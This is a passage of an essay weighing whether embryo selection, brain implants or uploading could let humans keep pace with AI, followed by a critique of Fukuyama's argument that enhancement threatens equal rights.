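Iterated embryo selection could go much further. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the cycle. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* suggests that this could raise a trait by several standard deviations and that the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. The startup Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, but nobody has yet turned such work into a treatment.

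Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had targeted only one gene, and the edits still did not come out as planned. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants. Also in 2018, James Lee and colleagues linked 1,271 variants to how long people stay in education, and each copy of a typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling. Hundreds of edits might add up to a large change, but biologists would have to know which variants cause the difference and alter them all without damaging the embryo. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, quoted in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, thinks that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

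The more basic problem with all these genetic methods is that children take a long time to grow up. If a human generation lasts 25 years and the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as it recently has on METR's tests, that length would double 75 times in one generation. This is only an illustration, since 75 doublings of a 12-hour task would give a task billions of times as long as the age of the universe. But the comparison hardly depends on the exact rate. If each doubling took two and a half years, there would still be ten in a generation, and machines could complete tasks about a thousand times as long, while a generation of children each chosen from ten embryos would gain 7 IQ points at best.

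One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines, so that an "ultraintelligent person" starts the loop by producing even better people. The argument may be sound, but each generation would have to grow up before it could produce the next. Iterated selection would remove that delay for every generation except the last. If a cycle took six months, ten cycles would take five years, and the child would then need another twenty or so to grow up. Genetic enhancement might therefore work better alongside a ban on superintelligence than as a substitute for one. Yudkowsky has suggested using the extra time a ban would provide to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve problems that are now too hard for them.

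### Brain implants

Brain implants can work on adults, so they avoid this delay. Neuralink's surgical robot threads 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes detect activity in nearby neurons, and software learns to infer which movement the person is attempting. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, became the first person to receive the implant. Within months he could control a computer cursor at about 8 bits a second on the company's test, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's staff using a mouse. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) By early 2026 about 20 people had the implant.

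Other research teams have decoded attempted speech. In 2023 two of them reported rates of 62 and 78 words a minute for people who could no longer speak intelligibly, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. This technology could transform the lives of people with paralysis, but it restores abilities most people already have, and so far at lower speeds.

Implants may not transmit information much faster than the body does. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A very good typist, for example, types about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. They found similar rates in tasks as different as memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, so the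 brain must discard almost everything it receives.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) uses these estimates to question Neuralink's ambition of "symbiosis" with AI. More electrodes would record neural activity more clearly, which should reduce errors and shorten the delay between intention and action. But an implant cannot send a decision the person has not yet made. Software might also pick up words the person had considered and rejected, and she would need time to confirm which ones she meant. Jiang therefore expects diminishing returns, though he accepts that people may have faster streams of thought that no one has yet measured.

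The figure of 10 bits a second is controversial. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Estimates also depend on what counts as information. One study put speech at 39 bits a second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates only about 13 bits a second for English conversation, because listeners can use context to predict much of what comes next.

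If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, a better implant might let someone control a robotic body with great skill, but it would not necessarily let her do physics any faster. To keep up with machines at intellectual work, she would need a higher limit on deliberate thought, which is the kind of limit the critics accept.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that it would be hard to build an implant that sends information into the brain better than the senses do, since a healthy retina already sends about 10 million bits a second. He also doubts that people could download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills, saying that a pattern of activity copied from a concert pianist's brain would not fit anyone else's, because it would be adapted to her hands and years of practice. Implants also carry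 risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage, which a paralysed patient may have good reason to accept but a healthy office worker may not.

### Which part of a merged being keeps pace

An implant could avoid the limit on human thought by doing the thinking itself. It would not need much bandwidth, because an answer is often much shorter than the reasoning behind it. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so telling someone which one to play takes about 5 bits. A novice with a chess program in her head could therefore beat any grandmaster. But she could do the same with a phone in her hand, and she would not have become good at chess in either case.

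Erler and Müller describe a common distinction between enhancements, which change how a person functions, and tools such as calculators, which do a task for her. Some philosophers reject this distinction. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if he relies on it the way other people rely on memory. On that view, a chess program might be part of the mind of a novice who uses it, and she might really be a great player. Even if it is, we can still ask whether the program would play any worse without the rest of her.

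Chess once seemed to show that people could keep pace with machines by working with them. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament in which players could consult any machine they liked. They beat teams that included grandmasters, apparently because they were better at deciding which computer to trust and when. Chess programs have since improved enormously, and a person who overrules one of the best is now much more likely to make its move worse than better.

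Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

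Suppose a machine gives the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 70 per cent. If the doctor overrules the machine in a fifth of cases, chosen at random, the team will be right only 86 per cent of the time. She improves on the machine's results only if she can recognise the cases in which she is more likely to be right. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

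People may contribute more to open-ended work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did worse when making decisions but tended to do better when creating something. In 2025, Niklas Holzner and colleagues combined 28 studies of creativity and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.27 standard deviations, though their ideas were much more alike. AI alone did about as well as people alone. These experiments tested models that are now out of date. If newer models also outperform people at creative work, the results on decisions suggest that people may stop adding much to it.

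This is awkward for Kurzweil, who expected the non-biological part of human intelligence to become far more powerful than the biological part. If a merged mind were a million times as capable as an ordinary one and the brain contributed what it does now, the brain would supply, by a crude estimate, a millionth of the total. A similar point came up in the reading group. When one participant suggested that a team of humans and AI had no upper limit to its intelligence, another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

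Still, people might be satisfied to direct the machine without adding to its abilities, as a rider decides where a much faster horse goes. Ten bits a second is enough to choose among about a thousand options every second, which is plenty for setting goals. But it is far too little for checking a large body of reasoning, so the person might not know whether she was steering the machine or merely approving its suggestions. Anyone who can direct a machine through an implant could also do so through a keyboard. If she would lose control of a machine on her desk, implanting it would not obviously help and might give it more influence over her.

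In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose a partnership between people and AI that needs no surgery. They want developers to build systems that are especially good at doing research with people, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself without them. People and machines would choose problems, design experiments and analyse mistakes together, and each would become more capable. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster and safer than leaving people out.

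Their claim about speed is plausible as long as people and machines are good at different things, and OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. But Weston and Foerster offer no experiment comparing the two approaches, and they accept that AI will outpace people "in more and more dimensions". As it does, waiting for a human partner will slow the work more and add less to it. Their claim about safety may hold for longer, since people at each stage would have more chances to change course. But people would then be in the partnership because somebody had decided to keep them there. A company that dropped them could go faster, so the plan would eventually require the same kind of agreement between rivals as a pause.

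### The pressure to enhance

People may feel obliged to enhance themselves even if it would not help them keep up with machines, because they also have to compete with one another. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes a sales pitch from Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, who thinks parents would be interested in a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They probably would be, but MIT has a limited number of places, so if every applicant's parents bought the same advantage, nobody's chances would improve. Parents would then be paying only to avoid putting their child at a disadvantage.

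Some benefits do not cancel out in this way. If everyone could concentrate better, there would be fewer road accidents, and scientists who were more capable might discover medicines that help everyone. Competition is therefore a poor reason to oppose all enhancement, though it is a much better reason not to assume that people want an enhancement just because they bought it.

The pressure can also come from people in authority. Erler and Müller are most concerned about soldiers, whose superiors could order them to use a brain implant. Some Chinese schools have already tried headbands that are supposed to measure pupils' attention, and employers have shown interest in similar devices, although researchers question how reliable they are. Erler and Müller think civilians are unlikely to be coerced into surgery in the foreseeable future. But an employer could still put heavy pressure on people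 by promoting those who had the surgery.

So far the pressure on most parents must be slight. City News Service reports that screening and choosing embryos costs between $50,000 and $200,000 for a full cycle, that the parents are mostly technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs, and that only hundreds of children had been born this way by 2025. If the price fell sharply, the pressure could grow quickly even if the tests became no more accurate, because parents would be responding to what they thought other parents were doing.

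The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people who gave in to this pressure might not stay ahead for long. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), he supposes that genetic enhancement improves steadily, as phones and computers do. Parents can choose a child's genes only once, and children conceived a few years later would have better enhancements. By mid-career, an enhanced woman would be competing with younger people whose advantages she could not match by training. Sparrow objects partly because she would lose jobs and status. He also fears that people, including the woman herself, would come to see her as an outdated product.

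The strength of Sparrow's argument depends on how fast enhancement improves. For a batch of five embryos, the estimated gain rose from 2.5 points in 2019 to the 5 that Nucleus claimed in 2026. If gains kept rising at that rate, a 45-year-old worker would face 25-year-old rivals with an average advantage of about 7 points, which her extra experience could easily outweigh. Embryo selection probably can't keep improving that fast. The argument is much stronger against iterated selection or large-scale editing, where a single technical advance might put one group of children far ahead of their older siblings.

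An unenhanced woman would be even worse off, so any parent would still have reason to enhance their children. This supports Sparrow's main concern, because it explains why nobody would leave the race even if everyone would prefer that it had never begun. A better objection to Sparrow's argument is that adults might be able to upgrade themselves with drugs, gene therapy or new implants.

The history of implants is discouraging, however. The American company Second Sight made an artificial retina that gave some blind people limited sight. It stopped supporting the device when it ran into financial trouble, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete electronics in their eyes. Someone who relied on an implant to keep her job would face the same danger, and machines might overtake her implant within months.

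### Uploading

An uploaded person would not have these problems, or at least not in the same form. If the program that ran her mind worked, engineers could run it on faster hardware, copy it and perhaps improve it. A thousand copies of one good engineer, each running a thousand times as fast as a brain, might keep up with machines that no biological person could.

Nobody is close to uploading a human brain. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of the connections among the roughly 139,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simplified computer model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many. In the same year scientists at Harvard and Google published a detailed reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of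 the whole. The data took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need well over a billion terabytes. A map also leaves out much of what an upload would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes as the person learns.

Agar thinks people should refuse to upload their minds even if it becomes possible. He modelled his argument in *Humanity's End* on Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because so much is at stake if God exists. Searle may be right that no computer can be conscious merely by running a program. In that case, an upload could talk and behave just as the person did without having any experiences, and anyone whose brain the scan had destroyed would be dead. Agar thinks a real possibility that Searle is right is reason enough to refuse, because a person who uploads risks her life for something she could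 do without. He expects that by the time anyone could upload a mind, medicine would also be able to keep people healthy for a very long time.

Let *p* be the chance that the person survives uploading, *U* the value of her life if she does, and *B* the value of her life if she stays biological. If death counts as zero, she should upload only if *pU* is greater than *B*. Suppose a biological life is worth 100. If an uploaded life is worth 120, she should upload only if she is more than about 83 per cent sure she will survive. If it is worth 1,000, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough. Agar's wager therefore depends on how much better an uploaded life would be, as well as on the risk of death.

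The philosopher Neil Levy objected that people can't avoid every action that might kill them, since even crossing a road might. He also thought Agar overestimated the risk and underestimated the benefits. The comparison with crossing a road is a little unfair, because that risk is tiny and well measured, while philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. But Levy is right that a possibility of death doesn't settle the question by itself. A dying patient whom doctors can't save has almost nothing to lose, so for her *B* is close to zero and even a small chance of survival may be worth taking.

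The machines could also change the calculation. Agar's alternative to uploading is a long, healthy and comfortable biological life. If machines had made that life poor or insecure, as Moravec feared, *B* would fall and uploading would become more reasonable. People might then accept a serious risk of death because staying human had become so unattractive, whereas Kurzweil envisions uploading as a triumph.

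The uncertainty would be hard to reduce by experiment. Researchers could ask the first people to be uploaded whether they felt fine, but an accurate copy of a cheerful person would say yes whether or not it felt anything. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) is confident that an upload would feel nothing, because he thinks that a central nervous system must grow biologically and that nobody could simulate one. He gives good reasons to think that emotion involves the whole body, including the heart, lungs and skin. But an upload might include a simulated body too, and he does not really show that this would be inadequate.

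Chalmers has given the best-known argument on the other side. He imagines surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so that her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness faded along the way, at some stage she would see only dim colours but sincerely insist that they were bright. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, and concludes that she would probably stay fully conscious. This is a reason for hope, though a follower of Searle could reply that the chips would make her insist the colours were bright whether or not she saw them that way.

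Even if the upload were conscious, it might be someone else. Suppose a scanner copies a woman's brain without harming it and starts the copy on a computer across the room. She is still lying in the scanner. If a technician then offered to kill her painlessly, the copy's survival would not reassure her. A scan that destroys the brain produces the same copy, so it is hard to see why that should reassure her either.

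Moravec and Kurzweil both suggested gradual replacement as a way around this problem. People already survive the slow replacement of most of the matter in their bodies, and if a woman stayed awake while machines took over the work of her brain piece by piece, there would be no moment at which she obviously died. But suppose surgeons kept all the neurons they removed and later reassembled them into a living brain. There would be at least as much reason to consider that brain hers as to consider the machine hers.

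Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from cases like these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is not identity but that somebody in the future has the right kind of connection to one's present memories, intentions and character, and a copy could have that. If he is right, a conscious upload may be about as good as ordinary survival, even if it is not strictly the same person. Many people cannot believe this about themselves, even if it seems convincing when they read it. Someone who accepts it still has to worry about Searle's objection, because a copy that feels nothing would not preserve what Parfit cared about.

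An upload that survived in Parfit's sense might still have to change a great deal. It would begin as a human mind on a fast computer, with a human memory and a human tendency to get bored, and it would compete with machines designed without either limitation. To keep up, it would have to rewrite itself repeatedly, and each revision would weaken its connection to the person who was scanned.

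## Francis Fukuyama on human nature and equal rights

A person could come through radical enhancement alive and unmistakably herself and still stop being her neighbours' equal. Fukuyama's main argument concerns this possibility. In *Our Posthuman Future* and his essay of 2004, it goes roughly like this:

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters far more than their differences.
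2. Transhumanists want to modify that essence.
3. If some people modified it and others did not, people would no longer share it.
4. So equal rights would lose their basis.

Fukuyama's conclusion could mean that enhanced and unenhanced people would no longer deserve the same rights, or that they would stop granting each other the same rights, whatever they deserved. He moves between this moral claim and this political prediction without much warning. They need different support, because the prediction depends on how people would behave.

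### Why equality might depend on biology

Fukuyama defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the human species and come from genes rather than the environment. A typical trait need not be universal, so language is part of human nature on this definition even though a few children never learn to speak. In the first chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, he describes people as cultural animals who learn from experience and teach their descendants, so people who share the same human nature can have very different families and governments.

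Fukuyama thinks human nature does not allow for every political system. Communist governments abolished private property, weakened the family and expected people to be as generous to humanity in general as to their relatives and friends. People kept resisting, and the planners had only crude tools, such as labour camps and propaganda, to change them. A government with drugs or genetic methods that altered what people wanted might meet much less resistance. This threat to liberal democracy would exist even if everyone received the same modification, and recognising it does not require a theory of rights.

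Fukuyama begins his argument about equality with Thomas Jefferson, who wrote near the end of his life that most people did not come into the world with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. In a talk on the book, Fukuyama (2002) treated this as an observation about human beings that could have been false. In 1776 black people and women had no political rights because the men in power thought both groups lacked the necessary intelligence or temperament. He argued that societies extended rights to them as people learned that this was untrue. Genetic enhancement might create real differences of the kind those men had imagined, especially if rich parents were the first to buy it for their children.

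Jefferson is a poor source of support for this view. In 1809 he wrote to the French bishop Henri Grégoire that black people's talents, whatever they were, were no measure of their rights, since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone else's person or property. Jefferson owned hundreds of slaves, so he did not live by this principle. But if he was right, equal rights never depended on equal ability, and giving some people better genes would not abolish those rights.

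In his reply to Fukuyama in *Reason*, Ronald Bailey argues from history that political equality has never rested on biology, since tyranny and slavery were common when everyone was unenhanced. This shows that a shared biology is not enough to produce equal rights, but Fukuyama claims that people could not keep equal rights without it. Bailey also expects genetic engineering to make people more alike in the long run, because parents would give their children advantages that other children already get naturally. That may be so if nearly everyone can afford it, but Fukuyama fears what will happen if the rich get it first.

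### Factor X

Fukuyama's argument for equal rights depends on a quality that all people have equally, however much they differ in talent. He calls it Factor X, and defines it as the essential human quality that remains when we strip away everything accidental about a person, such as looks, skin colour or social class. He wrote that people may cook, eat or enslave a creature that lacks Factor X, but doing the same to a human being is a crime against humanity.

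The obvious candidates for Factor X are reason, language, moral choice, sociability, consciousness and emotion, and Fukuyama refused to choose among them. Each has problems on its own. Many animals feel pain and fear, so basing rights on feeling would include too many creatures. A computer might reason without feeling anything. People also have these abilities to different degrees, so if reason alone conferred rights, cleverer people might seem to deserve more of them. Fukuyama concluded that Factor X is all of these qualities combined in a human whole. A chimpanzee may have consciousness and some culture, but not in the combination that allows people to produce politics, art and religion. He added that every member of the human species has the genes to develop into such a whole.

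This helps explain why he worries about enhancements that improve only one ability. If Factor X is the way many qualities fit together, a change to any of them might disturb it, whereas a drug that sharpened reasoning would leave it intact if Factor X were simply reason.

Tobey, in *What's Really Wrong*, also wants limits on genetic enhancement but thinks that Factor X cannot justify them. He finds the account circular, because Fukuyama sets out to discover what is special about human beings and concludes that it is the whole human being. Tobey also observes that many people could not produce art or politics, and that some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack the abilities needed to do so. Fukuyama can reply that they still have the human genetic endowment. But some disabilities are genetic, and a child with a severe genetic disorder may never have had the endowment he describes,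 even though he certainly meant his account to include her.

Tobey's other main complaint is that Fukuyama sometimes judges individuals and sometimes groups. Fukuyama judges an individual when he says that a person with Alzheimer's disease has lost the part of human dignity that would allow them to vote. He judges a group when he says that "virtually all" people have reason and moral choice, and that this supports equality for everyone. If rights depend on each person's abilities, they are already unequal, even without enhancement. If they depend on a group's average, Fukuyama has to explain why the group should be the human species, and not all mammals or a single race.

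### Whether there is a human essence

In his 2004 reply, Bostrom says Fukuyama assumes that there is a unique human essence, that only those who have it can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would eliminate it. Bostrom calls the idea of an essence deeply problematic, because the human gene pool changes constantly and research on apes has shown how much they resemble us. He doesn't pursue the point, but biologists and philosophers of biology have developed it much further.

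The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that Darwin had taught biologists to think of a species as a population of varying individuals, not as copies of a type. The philosopher David Hull applied this to people in *On Human Nature* (1986). Every atom of gold has 79 protons and nothing else does, but a species is more like a family, whose members belong to it by descent. Hull doubted that any important trait was shared by all human beings and by no other creature. Even if one were, evolution could change it. He also asked why people could not have the same rights even if they were essentially different.

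Fukuyama's definition of human nature survives this criticism because it covers only what is typical of humans. But typical traits cannot ground equal rights for everyone, which is the role he gives to Factor X. Biologists have not found a universal essence that would protect every human being. There may well be a typical human nature, but some people fall outside it, and they are often the people who most need protection.

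The philosopher Allen Buchanan is willing to suppose that human nature exists, but denies that changing it would be wrong in itself. In *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009), he points out that human nature includes bad characteristics as well as good ones. Some writers fear that without human nature we would have no standard for judging what is good. Buchanan answers that we already use a standard when we call parts of human nature bad. *Keeping Up With the Cloneses*, a New Republic review of Fukuyama's book, draws on John Stuart Mill for the related point that people who dig, plough, build or wear clothes are already refusing to follow nature.

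Fukuyama had anticipated this kind of objection. He accepted that violence is natural, but argued that people also have a natural tendency to control it, and that they can recognise some natural desires as more fundamental than others. This is sensible, but it concedes most of Buchanan's point. Someone who ranks natural desires is using judgement to decide which parts of human nature deserve protection, and could use the same judgement to decide which parts to change.

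### Whether rights depend on it

Bostrom denies that only beings with a human essence can have rights. He imagines a visitor from outer space who is conscious and can make moral choices as people do. He thinks refusing her moral status because she lacked a human essence would be like refusing it because of her sex or skin colour.

In the 2025 interview *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Joseph Walker asked Fukuyama whether he would have denied rights to Neanderthals. Fukuyama thought most people would not regard them as human. He would still want to protect them from pain and from losing their children, but if a species never developed past the mental age of seven, he saw a strong argument against giving its members the full set of human rights. He also compared his dog to a child of three or four, and thought people might discover that many animals come close to having parts of Factor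 X.

This view is humane, but it concedes much of the argument. It allows nonhuman beings to have rights and bases those rights on what they can feel and do. An enhanced woman could feel and do everything an ordinary citizen can, so by this test she would keep every right she had. Whether she could claim more rights than other people is a separate question.

### Whether enhancement would destroy it

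Bostrom thinks moral status can depend on a human essence only if we define the essence very broadly, for example as the capacity for moral agency. But enhancement would not destroy an essence defined that way. Someone who lived longer, remembered more and had better control of her emotions would still be able to tell right from wrong and act accordingly, and might do it better.

This is convincing for the changes Bostrom lists, but people might want different ones. Fukuyama told Walker that all societies would like their members to be more compliant, and that genetic engineers might aim for this. He thought that evolution had probably given people a willingness to take risks and break rules for good reasons, and that a society that bred it out would be less free and less innovative. A person designed to be obedient might also be a poorer moral agent.

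Fukuyama's favourite warning is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a government breeds people in castes and keeps them content with drugs. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* replies that these people are not posthumans, because their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. Bostrom's remedy is to protect the freedom of individuals and parents to choose. That may be enough against a tyrant, but it would not prevent parents from choosing a child who is easier to raise, or an adult from taking a drug to feel happier about a bad job. Fukuyama saw an early case of this in Ritalin. Some children need it, but he thought doctors also prescribed it to others because their parents were busy and their schools overburdened.

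*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* also distinguishes dignity as moral status, which includes the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence of character. Posthumans could have dignity in either sense. Bostrom suspects that Fukuyama imagines a fixed supply of moral status, so that admitting new kinds of people would push out infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. The history of Western societies suggests otherwise, since they have extended full status to men without property, women and people who are not white without taking it away from those who already had it. However, none of these groups was far more capable than everyone else, as posthumans would be.

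### Linked traits

Fukuyama's other argument against enhancement, which does not involve rights, is that people's good characteristics depend on their bad ones. In his 2004 essay, he wrote that without aggression people could not defend themselves, without a preference for their own group they would not be loyal to those close to them, and without jealousy they would never feel love. He thought that modifying one of these traits would therefore change the others, and that nobody would ever be able to predict the result.

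Some traits are linked. Two copies of a particular gene variant cause sickle-cell disease, but one copy gives a child considerable protection against malaria. If doctors removed the variant from everyone in a region with malaria, they would prevent sickle-cell disease but cause more malaria. But biologists know about this link and can estimate the harm that removing the variant would do, so the effects of changing linked traits can sometimes be predicted.

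A breeding experiment begun in 1959 comes closer to what Fukuyama had in mind. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation. Over the following decades, some developed floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, which he had not selected for. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where some of these traits already existed. The experiment gives some support to the idea that changing one trait changes others, but it counts against Fukuyama's particular examples, because the foxes became more affectionate as they became less aggressive. They wagged their tails, whined for attention and licked their handlers.

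The evidence from people is mixed. In 2017 Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 patients who were taking antidepressants for depression, and 46 per cent reported that their emotions had become blunted, though depression itself can also blunt emotions. Blunting can weaken pleasure and affection as well as sadness, which is the kind of link Fukuyama fears. Bailey replies that people who take these drugs say they feel restored to their true selves, and both effects could occur in different patients.

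Geneticists measure how closely the genetic influences on two traits go together with the genetic correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the influences are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. If selection lowers the genetic tendency to jealousy by one standard deviation, it will on average lower the genetic tendency to loyalty by *r* standard deviations. If *r* were 0.3, 91 per cent of the genetic variation in loyalty (1 − *r*²) would be independent of jealousy, so parents could in principle select for less jealousy and more loyalty. If *r* were 0.95, less than 10 per cent would be independent, and it would be very hard to separate the two traits.

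To support Fukuyama, researchers would need to find that the traits he names are highly correlated, or that treatments which reduce one reliably reduce the other. Even then, their results would come from people within the normal range, and we can learn little from people who are more or less jealous about someone who cannot feel jealousy at all. This uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about removing an emotion entirely, but a much weaker reason not to reduce it moderately.

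Buchanan doubts that the links are generally so tight. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argues that if every change to an organism upset everything else in it, natural selection could hardly have improved one part without ruining the rest.

*All Too Human*, a review in In These Times, uses Fukuyama's own claim that human traits are intricately linked to argue that genetic engineers will never get far with complex traits such as memory, so there is little to fear. That conclusion is too hasty, because engineers might improve children's memory and discover only years later that the children could not forget anything, and the children would have to live with the failed experiment.

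Fukuyama also thinks death is useful. In his view, people form their outlook by the age of about 30 and seldom change it, so societies adapt mainly when one generation replaces another. Research on scientists provides some evidence for this. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that when an eminent biologist died early, scientists who had not worked with that person published more in the field. But elections, term limits and compulsory retirement can also remove people from powerful positions.

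### A political line

Near the end of his discussion of Factor X, Fukuyama says there is a "prudential" reason not to rank people's political rights too finely, because nobody agrees on exactly which characteristics qualify a person for rights. Tobey calls this "a staggering admission", because the whole discussion was supposed to identify those characteristics. The admission also suggests a better argument than the one Fukuyama was making.

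A political line can be useful even if it matches no sharp division in nature. Most democracies let people vote at 18, although some 15-year-olds would vote more wisely than their parents. The alternative would be to test everyone, but whoever wrote and marked the tests could abuse them, as officials in the American South did for decades when they used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting. A rule that gives basic rights to every human being does not require a human essence. It is easy to apply and hard to abuse, and it protects people who would fail any test of reason or language.

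A sympathetic review of Fukuyama's book in The Christian Century suggests why this might not satisfy him. It agrees with him that rights need to be rooted in human nature, because otherwise they are vulnerable to prejudice and political convenience. People can redraw a line that they drew for practical reasons. But a belief in human nature has not protected the line very well either, since slaveholders believed in human nature and denied that their slaves fully shared it.

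The defence is also not enough to count against enhancement, because a law could give equal rights to everyone with human parents, enhanced or not. Fukuyama would have to show that people would stop accepting such a law once the differences between them grew large enough. He told Walker that commoners in the Middle Ages were shorter than aristocrats because they ate badly, and that the difference in height strengthened the belief that the classes should have different political standing.

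Roderick Floud and colleagues found in *Height, Health and History* (1990) that in the early nineteenth century, poor 14-year-old boys in London were about six inches shorter than upper-class boys of the same age at the military college at Sandhurst. Yet Parliament gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, when rich people were still noticeably taller than poor ones. Visible inequality evidently does not rule out political equality. Fukuyama's prediction could still come true, because a large gap in intelligence might be harder to ignore.

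### The regulation he proposed

Fukuyama wanted governments to allow research but steer its uses towards therapy and away from attempts to redesign people, first through national regulators and later through international rules. He answered the objection that patients and scientists would go abroad by saying that nobody thinks theft and murder should be legal just because some people get away with them.

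Fukuyama later worked out the details for the United States in a report with Franco Furger, which he summarised in *Beyond Bioethics* (The American Interest, 2006). They called for a new federal agency to oversee reproductive medicine, because responsibility was divided among the Food and Drug Administration, the National Institutes of Health and the states. Both men supported research on embryonic stem cells and thought the Bush administration's policy too restrictive. According to Dvorsky's *Bailey on Fukuyama's 'eugenics'* (2007), they modelled the agency on Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The agency would have judged new methods on ethics as well as safety and effectiveness, and it would have overseen IVF and sex selection. Furger and Fukuyama also wanted wide public consultation, partly to stop interest groups from capturing the agency.

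Bailey reported the launch in Reason's *Medievalizing Biotech Regulation*, under a subheading that accused Fukuyama of wanting to control people's reproductive decisions. The charge has some force, because an agency that decides which embryos parents may choose has power over very private matters, and its next head, perhaps a Christian or a libertarian, might have different ideas from Fukuyama's. Fukuyama would answer that these decisions also affect the child, who has no say in them, and may affect everyone else's equality.

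The agency would also have had to separate therapy from enhancement. This can be hard, as with Ritalin, because Fukuyama thinks attention deficit disorder is only the far end of a normal range of behaviour. Regulators could still draw a line by deciding how severe a problem must be before doctors may treat it. The line would be arbitrary in places, but that is a less serious problem for a rule for doctors than for a theory of who has rights.

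The United States never created the agency. From late 2015 Congress used spending laws to stop the FDA from considering trials that would make heritable changes to embryos, but American companies could still sell the intelligence scores for embryos described earlier. British clinics may not select embryos for intelligence, but *The Guardian* reported in late 2025 that some British patients had obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring. Fukuyama's comparison with theft is fair, since a law can be worthwhile even if some people evade it. But if wealthy parents can evade this one most easily, it may do little to prevent the inequality he fears.

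### His views on intelligent machines

*Our Posthuman Future* treated machines as the easier problem. Fukuyama wrote that threats like the self-copying devices Joy feared were obvious, so people would take precautions, whereas biotechnology mixed clear benefits with subtle harms. He thought information technology did little damage and needed little regulation, and he credited personal computers with weakening dictatorships. He also argued that a computer without subjective experience could not deserve moral consideration, however sophisticated its output.

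He still holds that last view. In 2025 he told Walker that the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's, was ridiculous, because chatbots could already pass in many respects without any sign that they felt anything. He borrowed the writer Robert Wright's example of a robot programmed to pull its hand from a flame when a sensor detects heat, which it can do without feeling pain. Fukuyama admitted that he had no idea how anyone could find out whether a machine had feelings. He declined to predict what would happen to politics if millions of people became convinced that machines were conscious and deserved rights.

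Fukuyama has changed his mind about information technology. He told Walker that the internet had proved much more disruptive than he had imagined, and that it had destroyed the shared factual knowledge that democracies depend on. He still thinks biotechnology is the more fundamental challenge, because it could change human nature and not just human behaviour. But he now expects general-purpose AI to have enormous consequences, and to develop faster than institutions can adapt.

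His main concern about AI in that interview was power. He asked whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, and suspected that they eventually would. Factor X is little help here, because a machine with no feelings and no claim to rights could still run an army or a bank. In 2013, Fukuyama argued that organisations should give more authority to more capable officials. He would trust economists at the Federal Reserve with difficult judgements, but give airport screeners simple rules. If capability were all that mattered, people should hand more decisions to machines as they improved. To resist that conclusion, he would need to add that people must be able to overrule and dismiss whoever they delegate decisions to.

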